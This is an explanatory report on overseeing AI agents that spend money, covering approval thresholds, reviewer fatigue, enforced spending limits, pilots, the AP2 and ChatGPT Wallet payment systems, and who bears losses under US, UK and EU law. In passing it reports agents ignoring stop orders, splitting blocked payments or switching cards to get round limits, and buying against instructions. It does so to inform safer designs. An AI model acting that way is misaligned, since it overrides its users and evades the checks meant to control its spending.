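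Some useful rules depend on what the agent has already bought. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) gives two examples: requiring approval before the first purchase from a merchant, and banning payments to two vendors for the same thing within an hour. Cloudflare's announced controls are an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum payment, which cannot enforce either rule. The user needs other software to record purchases and check each new payment against them.

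Stripe lets a firm's own software approve or decline each card payment as it happens. By default, the software has two seconds to respond before the card's standard rules apply. Nobody can review a purchase in two seconds, so any human approval has to come before the agent tries to pay. The standard rules also have to be strict enough to limit spending on their own if the firm's software fails.

A spending limit can stop an agent halfway through a job. An agent with a $100 limit might buy a $90 outbound train ticket and then find that the return costs $120. The agent should know its limits in advance and price the whole trip before it buys anything.

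Helper agents can safely share one budget if the software reserves money before each payment. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that instead gives each helper a share and subtracts it from the parent agent's budget. An early version accepted negative shares, so an agent with $20 could have given a helper −$5 and ended up with $25. The same version let agents carry on after the dollar budget had run out. The developers fixed both faults, but a user should test any new limit by trying to exceed it with a small sum.

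### When the agent should ask

Suppose asking costs the user $2 of attention, and 4% of unreviewed purchases lose their full price because the item is wrong or never arrives. Without a review, a purchase at price *P* has an expected loss of 0.04 × *P*. Asking is worthwhile when

0.04 × *P* > $2, or *P* > $2 / 0.04 = $50

The agent should therefore buy without asking up to $50 and ask above that.

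The threshold depends on how likely a purchase is to fail and how much the user could recover. If 10% of purchases from new sellers fail, the agent should ask about those above $20. If half of all bad purchases can be returned for a full refund, the general threshold doubles to $100. For a subscription, *P* is the total the user commits to pay. A risk-averse user would want the agent to ask at a somewhat lower price, because the formula counts only the average loss.

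Firms may use much higher thresholds. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of an advertising agent that must pause a $25,000 purchase because its limit is $20,000. With a 4% error rate, that limit would make sense only if each review cost $800. A firm that sets it presumably expects a much lower error rate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a stricter rule that irreversible actions, including purchases, always need approval. For a $4 pack of pens, approval would use $2 worth of attention to avoid an expected loss of 16 cents. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. For purchases, the formula can set the boundary between what the software allows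 and what it sends to a person.

The $50 threshold assumes that the user's review catches every error. If it catches only a share *d* of errors, asking is worthwhile when *P* > $2 / (0.04 × *d*). Three studies suggest how large *d* might be, although none had people review purchases made with their own money.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who saw the original instructions, the exact action and a statement of its consequences approved 24.2%. This second group took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and approved fewer of the legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

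In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

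The lowest refusal rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline researchers call approval fatigue.

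| Who reviews | Share of errors caught | Ask above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A perfect reviewer | 100% | $50 |
| Volunteers who saw the consequences | 75.8% | $66 |
| People who approved every action in a simulated day | 59.6% | $84 |
| Volunteers who saw a short description | 45% | $111 |
| Coding testers early in a session | 17% | $294 |
| Coding testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | $1,000 |

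A higher threshold doesn't make a tired reviewer safe to rely on. At a 5% catch rate, reviewing a $1,000 purchase removes only $2 of its $40 expected loss. Per-payment and per-period spending limits have to contain the remaining risk.

An agent can save its user more money by asking about fewer purchases. Suppose it makes 50 purchases of $20 and ten of $500, each with a 4% chance of being a mistake that loses the full price. The expected loss is $40 on the small purchases and $200 on the large ones. Suppose also that each question takes $2 worth of the user's attention. If the agent asks about all 60 purchases and the user, tired of being asked, catches only 5% of the mistakes, the user gives $120 worth of attention to save $12. If it asks only about the ten large ones and the user catches 17%, the user gives $20 worth of attention to save $34.

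### Better questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies a limit on how often an agent may interrupt its user. A spending agent limited to five questions a week should save them for the purchases with the largest expected losses.

Instead of asking the user, an agent can also look for the answer itself, for example by reading a shop's refund policy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the choice between searching and asking. In one example, an agent should ask at once if a question costs up to 1.5 units, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. The number of searches rises slowly with the cost of asking because each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed.

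Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests, especially under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, so it is a poor reason to raise an agent's limits. The paper suggests that each request show whether the user could undo the action. For a purchase, this would mean showing the refund terms next to the price.

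A user could also approve a whole shopping list at once. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of its individual requests. People seem to read the plans, although the higher rejection rate may just reflect that plans contain more to disagree with.

Another model can do some of the reviewing. In the same experiment, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If a check like that cost 5 cents per purchase, it would be worth running on anything above about $1.40. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were plainly dangerous, while a bad deal on headphones is harder to spot. In Anthropic's office shop, the supervising agent also approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it denied.

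An automatic check also achieves little if it only passes the decision to a tired user. Yan had a model review the simulated day for a second group. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but the participants still approved 46% of them.

Standing rules did no better. Yan let a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money and three other kinds of action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. When the agent asked, 61% bought the insurance and 61% bought the lounge pass, compared with 35% and 32% of the people who approved every action. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the groups may have differed, and some travellers might want insurance. Still, "ask me about spending" leaves the user to decide on each purchase, and a rule such as "no extras above $10" would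 have decided both purchases in advance.

### Scaling leverage to volatility

A fixed leverage limit allows very different risks in different markets. The trading agents that Barton and colleagues studied used a typical leverage of 5 in every market, so a typical hourly price move produced a gain or loss of about 1.5% of the money behind a position in the calmest markets and 8.8% in the most volatile.

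To keep the risk steady, the user chooses the hourly gain or loss they can accept, and the trading software calculates

leverage = acceptable move / hourly volatility

The last column below holds the move at its level in the calmest markets, 1.54%.

| Market | Hourly volatility | Move at leverage of 5 | Leverage for a move of 1.54% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calmest | 0.308% | 1.5% | 5.0 |
| Second | 0.492% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
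| Third | 0.703% | 3.5% | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 0.939% | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 1.218% | 6.1% | 1.3 |
| Wildest | 1.752% | 8.8% | 0.9 |

A leverage of 0.9 means that the agent borrows nothing and keeps a tenth of the money in cash.

The acceptable move should be based on what the user can tolerate, not on how the agent behaves in calm markets. If a user can tolerate a typical daily move of 4% and hourly moves are independent, the acceptable hourly move is 4% / √24, or about 0.82%. The right leverage is then about 2.7 in the calmest markets and 0.5 in the most volatile.

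The formula also needs a fixed maximum, because volatility is measured from past price moves. After a day with hourly moves of only 0.05%, it would give the same user a leverage of 16, and a sudden shock could then do the most harm. If the agent holds several positions that tend to move together, the formula should treat them as one.

An automatic exit at a 2% loss rarely triggers within an hour in a calm market, but in the most volatile markets, ordinary hourly price movements can come close to triggering it. Allowing a larger loss before the exit makes this less likely, but when Barton and colleagues tested wider exits in the most volatile quarter of the market, results worsened by about 0.69 percentage points per position. Taking a smaller position reduces the loss without changing the exit threshold.

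The researchers recommend that the trading tool scale the leverage, instead of a line in the prompt asking the agent to do so.

### Instructions and enforced rules

*Agent Contracts* (2026) describes stating a budget in the prompt as "soft enforcement" because it relies on the agent to regulate itself. Under "hard enforcement", a monitor outside the model halts the agent once it breaches a limit.

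Instructions often work. The trading agents closely followed the leverage their users named, and a short rule about holding cash sharply reduced a model's share in stocks. Instructions can also express wishes that a payment provider can't check, because it sees the amount and the merchant but doesn't know that the user already owns the snowboard or that the hotel is 40 minutes from the beach.

Nothing compels an agent to follow its instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

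An agent can try to get around an enforced rule. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way forward after a user denies them permission. An agent whose $200 payment fails might split it into four or try a different card. A low enough daily spending limit keeps the split payments from adding up to $200, and the agent can't try a different card if it has access to only one.

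Enforced rules can also fail. A monitor can measure the cost of a model call only after the call ends, so the last call can push spending over the budget. In one 48-hour period, a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions in Barton and colleagues' system without the automatic exits meant to protect them. The researchers' remedy is to open each position and its exit in a single operation, so that neither can exist without the other.

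The software can be simple. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line counter kept spending within the budget in all 30 trials, the same result as a specially built library. It is more important that the agent can't edit the counter or make payments that bypass it.

Users should enforce any limit that must not be broken at the point of payment, and use the prompt for preferences that need judgement. The prompt should also state the enforced limits so that the agent can plan around them. Some agents treated "up to 33%" as a target, so it may be worth adding "You don't need to use the full amount".

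### When the agent spends too little

A spending limit cannot make an agent spend. An agent that buys nothing stays within every limit its designer sets, and raising them all tenfold would not change its behavior.

When an agent's purchases fail, the user should first check whether the limits blocked them. *APEX* (2026) tested spending rules for agents that pay for online services. The rules cut spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper treats the blocked requests as the intended result, but a user might disagree if those requests were worth paying for. If the log contains many sensible requests just above a limit, the user should raise that limit.

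If the log shows few attempts, the agent is taking too little risk. A different model may help, but the user should test that model on the same choices before switching, because it may take too much risk instead.

A stated target may be enough. "Keep about 60% in shares" or "spend about $200 on trial advertisements this month, and I will add more if they use it up" tells the agent how much risk the user wants. The target should be an amount to invest or spend, because a profit target can lead an agent that has fallen behind to gamble.

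The user can also ask for a report of opportunities the agent declined, with the price, the odds it assumed and its reason. For the firm with a thousand trips a year, the report would list every time the agent declined the cheaper non-refundable ticket. The firm could mark those choices as too cautious and have the agent use them as examples.

Nobody seems to have tested such reports on spending agents. In Xue's trading simulations, feedback about past risks helped some models but not others, so the user should check whether the report changes the agent's next choices. If the report shows that the agent overestimated the chance of fraud, the agent needs better information about sellers rather than a greater willingness to take risks.

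### Running a pilot

A pilot gives the agent real work and a small budget, which can be just a few dollars. Cloudflare suggests that $10 will let an agent try many online services that cost a few cents each. The user can start by requiring approval for every payment, as Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* does by default for trades, and then gradually raise the amount the agent can spend without approval.

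Before the pilot, the user should write down what counts as success, such as no payment outside the allowed sellers and at most one bad purchase in 50. The review then covers the payments that went through, those the limits blocked, the questions the agent asked and the opportunities it declined. It should also compare each approved amount with the final charge. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant gets approval for $75 and charges $92.

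An agent can go many purchases without an error by luck. If 4% of its purchases go wrong, it has a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of making 50 without an error. The user needs to see 74 purchases in a row without an error to rule out a 4% error rate with 95% confidence.

Trading pilots need even more time. Barton and colleagues found that agents with identical prompts could end up about $3,500 apart. Trades on the same day also depend on the same market moves, and treating them as independent made the researchers' margins of error about 2.5 times too small. Two hundred trades over four days are therefore weak evidence. In a short pilot, leverage, position sizes and rule breaches are more useful to track than profit.

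An agent that spends small sums well may not spend large ones well. Some models become more cautious as the stakes rise, so an agent that takes the right amount of risk for its user at $100 may take too little at $10,000. Buying $50 of office supplies also doesn't test whether an agent can understand a $5,000 contract with a cancellation fee, and a large order can move the price of an asset that a small one wouldn't affect. The user may also review the first ten purchases much more carefully than the next hundred.

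Before each increase, the user can give the agent hypothetical choices at the new size and compare its answers with their own. Raising one limit at a time makes it easier to tell what caused any change in behaviour. If the designer doubles her agent's $600 budget after each satisfactory month, it reaches $4,800 after three reviews, which must also be a sum she can afford to lose.

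## Authorising payments and deciding who bears a loss

Spending controls cap how much an agent can lose, but who pays for the loss depends on what the user authorised, what records exist and which law applies.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for a conference and spend no more than $400. A well-known chain has a refundable room for $380, and a booking site that the user has never heard of has a non-refundable one for $300. There is a 15% chance that the conference dates change, and a 5% chance that the dates stay the same but the site never passes the booking to the hotel. In either case, a user who booked the cheaper room has to buy another for $380.

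| Room | Nothing goes wrong (80%) | Something goes wrong (20%) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refundable, known chain | $380 | $380 | $380 |
| Non-refundable, unknown site | $300 | $680 | $376 |

The agent books the $300 room. A risk-neutral user saves $4 on average, but anyone who would pay more than $4 to avoid a one-in-five chance of a $680 bill would have been better off with the refundable room. The price is under the limit and the user asked for a booking, so a payment system that checks only those two things will approve it.

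### From instruction to payment

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards.

The protocol is built on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised the agent to buy and on what terms. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies that handle the money what the agent may pay. The launch version had intent, cart and payment mandates, and some articles still use those names. Either kind of mandate in the current version can be open, listing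 conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one specific purchase.

If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates. If they want the agent to buy in their absence, the agent must first restate its interpretation of their request, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The user then approves open mandates, for example with a fingerprint, on a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model.

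Once the agent has found a room, the merchant signs the checkout, committing itself to the contents and price. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anybody alters it. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits and supplies a payment token. The merchant compares the checkout with the user's conditions, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. Ordinary code must do all these checks, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

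| Step | Checked | Not checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The user approves the agent's version of the task | Whether that version includes everything the user cares about |
| Checkout | The purchase meets the signed conditions | Whether it suits the user's attitude to risk |
| Credential | The payment is within the signed limits | Whether the seller is reliable, unless the user named the sellers |
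| Payment | The token belongs to this checkout | Whether the seller will deliver |
| Dispute | The mandates and receipts match | Who should bear the loss |

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight limits that a user can sign. They cover the payee, the payment method, the company that initiates a bank payment, the amount of one payment, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, the date, and the checkout mandate the payment belongs to. In its worked example, the user allows the agent to pay one merchant up to $200 within an hour, and the agent signs a $199 payment 13 seconds later.

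None of the eight conditions concerns refund terms. A list of approved payees would have stopped the agent from paying the unknown site, but not from booking a non-refundable room at the chain. Developers can define further conditions if they supply a rule that code can evaluate. These could include "refundable until June 1", if the merchant's checkout gives its refund terms in a form that software can read, but not "nothing too risky". The documentation gives the example of two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the price, but not whether the seats are close enough.

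The specification defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but its example value is 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A developer who confuses the two units could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

### What the record can prove

In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hash and compare the mandates with the receipts to see what the user approved, what the merchant offered and what the processor charged. If the agent had paid $450 for the room, the investigator would see that the payment exceeded the user's limit and that the credential provider should have refused it.

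For the $300 room, the record would show that everyone followed the rules. If the user had typed "nothing non-refundable" but the agent had left this out of the mandate, the record would support the merchant, because the user approved the mandate without that condition. AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants, and it leaves others to resolve disputes.

AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after the user approves. If the user and the provider later disagree about what the user approved, the provider's signature is weaker evidence than the user's own would be.

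Many purchases will have no such record. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one, using access to the shop that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. AP2 would help if every company involved used it, because a purchase without the user present needs an open mandate, which this user never approved.

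The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also have the US standards agency NIST identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop and the payment.

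### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

ChatGPT Wallet currently works much like AP2 with the user present. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network then issues a token with a separate card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the user's real one. The approval leaves a record of what the user authorised.

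This lets the user reject the $300 room if they notice that it is non-refundable. Merchants still control returns. The card's usual protections apply to eligible disputes, such as those over defective items, but a room that exists and matches its description isn't defective.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A $400 limit for hotels this week would have allowed the $300 room.

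Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, helps merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from hostile bots. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, so the merchant can verify the agent and see whether it has come to browse or to pay. Each signature is tied to that site and expires quickly, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. The protocol reduces the risk of fraud but does not test whether the agent chose well.

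Visa's protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. OpenAI asks merchants to recognise the same method, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026). A merchant's fraud system may still decline an agent's purchase.

According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express is currently the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI agents. A user would need to read the terms to find out whether booking a suitable room with unsuitable refund conditions counts as an incorrect purchase.

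### Who pays under US law

US law separates payments that nobody authorised from purchases that went wrong. The table shows who is likely to bear the loss in each case.

| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | UK credit card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief stole and used the card | Bank, except for up to $50 if the user reports it promptly | Card issuer, except for up to $50 | Card issuer, except for up to £35 |
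| The site never provided the room | Depends on card network rules | Merchant or issuer, if the user disputes the charge in time | Merchant or issuer, usually if the price was over £100 |
| The dates moved and the room was non-refundable | User | User | User |
| The agent bought something the user had forbidden | Probably the user | Probably the user | Unsettled |

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, covers debit cards and bank accounts. Under the rule, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. A user who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit is $500, but a user who fails to report transfers within 60 days of receiving a statement that shows them can lose more.

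These limits don't protect a user who gave someone else the card. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, if a user gives a card to a family member or co-worker who spends more than the user allowed, the user is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person is no longer authorised. If the same rule applies to agents, a user who withdraws an agent's permission should tell the bank as well as the agent's provider.

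Nobody has firmly settled how Regulation E applies when a user gives card details to an AI agent. The regulation refers to a "person", which includes companies but not software. A court could treat the agent as the user's own tool, in which case the user initiated the transfer, or treat the agent's provider as the person who received the card. Under either reading, the user probably bears the loss. The answer is less clear if a malicious website tricks the agent into paying a thief, because the official interpretation protects consumers when someone obtains their card details by fraud.

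For credit cards, Regulation Z limits the user's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had "apparent authority", meaning that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for the merchant to believe the buyer had permission. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had given a pilot a fuel card for certain flights only. The pilot charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights, and a federal appeals court held that the company had to pay.

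The fuel sellers in that case could not have known about the restriction. A merchant that receives an AP2 mandate sees the relevant conditions, so it would have a harder time arguing that it believed the agent was allowed to exceed them. Signed limits may therefore give users a legal advantage as well as a technical one, although no court seems to have tested this.

Credit card users can also dispute a charge if the merchant did not deliver what was agreed, normally within 60 days of the statement. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has no equivalent. The user of the unknown booking site is therefore better protected with a credit card if the room doesn't exist, but neither card helps if the dates change.

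Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, as saying that banks treat purchases by an authorised agent as the user's responsibility, which fits the official interpretation. Painter recommends that agents verify the user's identity again. His company has a commercial interest in that advice, and another identity check would not have changed the hotel booking.

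### UK and EU rules

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, in a form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay the first £35, or the whole loss if they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. EU law is similar, with a limit of €50 instead of £35. The bank's record that somebody used the card does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

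This leaves room for dispute when an agent ignores its instructions. The user may argue that they consented to a search, not a purchase, while the bank may reply that the user gave the agent the means to pay. The regulations were written for people and companies and do not directly address this case.

EU rules generally require a customer's approval of an online payment to be tied to a specific amount and payee. Having users approve each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet does, fits that requirement more easily than an open mandate that allows a range of prices and several sellers.

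UK and EU customers can also ask for a refund of a merchant-initiated payment if they did not approve the exact amount in advance and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. This might help with a surprise $390 charge, but not with a $300 room booked under a $400 limit, because that price is low.

Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card company share the seller's liability for a breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. It generally requires a direct link between the customer, the card company and the seller. That link could be weaker if the agent's provider buys a hotel room and resells it to the user. ChatGPT Wallet avoids this problem by having users deal directly with businesses.

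### Banks and agents that log in

Some users give an agent their bank password instead of using a mandate or wallet. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that several large US banks have found such agents in customers' accounts. The customer has usually given permission, but most banks require people to log in themselves. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that sharing a password with an unvetted agent breaks the bank's terms.

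Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Banks are also rewriting their terms, and most already allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money. Mills's sources describe agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions. However, most of these sources are anonymous, and Morgan Stanley told her it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

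The rules on losses help explain the banks' caution. A bank may have to refund a transfer made by a thief but not one that the customer authorised, and Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity came from the customer. Blocking all agents limits that risk but also stops transfers that customers want. Banks also have a commercial reason to block agents, which could move customers' savings to competitors with better rates.

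Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that United Airlines will stop agents from booking tickets and that Amazon prevents them from buying on its site. Agents that can't buy from familiar sellers may be left with less familiar ones, which could increase the risk to their users.

### How liability changes the amount of risk

Suppose a developer could add a check of refund terms for 10 cents a booking, and the check would prevent three unwanted non-refundable bookings in every hundred. Each of these costs a user $300, so the check would save an average of $9 per booking. The developer has an obvious reason to add it if it bears these losses itself, but if users bear them, it pays 10 cents and gains only a better reputation.

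Making the developer pay for every bad outcome would cause the opposite mismatch. With the $300 room, the developer would refund $300 in a fifth of cases, or $60 per booking on average, and receive none of the user's savings. Its agent would learn to book only refundable rooms, even for users who don't mind the risk.

Users' incentives would also change. A user who could reclaim $300 whenever the cheap room went wrong would pay 0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $380 = $316 on average, and would want the agent to take the gamble every time. The human delegate who shared a client's gains but not the losses was in the same position. The user would also have little reason to write clear instructions.

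Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears a loss, for example by assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. She compares this with the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry assigned certain fraud losses to whoever had not adopted the technology. Wagman founded Integria AI, a company that may benefit from new rules for agents, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

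For the hotel room, this principle would make the site pay if the room didn't exist, and the developer pay if the agent ignored or left out a condition the user had stated. The user would bear the loss if they had accepted a non-refundable room knowing that the dates might move. The hard case is a user who said nothing about refunds. The agent could easily have asked, which is a reason for the developer to bear at least part of the loss if the agent had no good evidence of what the user wanted. But it is much harder to establish whether an agent should have asked than whether a card had a chip.

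The companies that write the payment standards are unlikely to settle who bears a loss themselves because, as Wagman points out, each would prefer it to be somebody else. PayPal, for example, says accountability under AP2 rests with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and leaves out the agent's developer.

Merchants and platforms may also profit from the risks users take. A hotel site earns more if agents accept non-refundable terms, so it has a reason to display those offers prominently. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases for now, but a platform that earned commission on them would have a reason to favour the sellers who paid most. Wagman therefore proposes a duty of loyalty like the one financial advisers owe their clients, with disclosure of any payments that influence the agent's choice.
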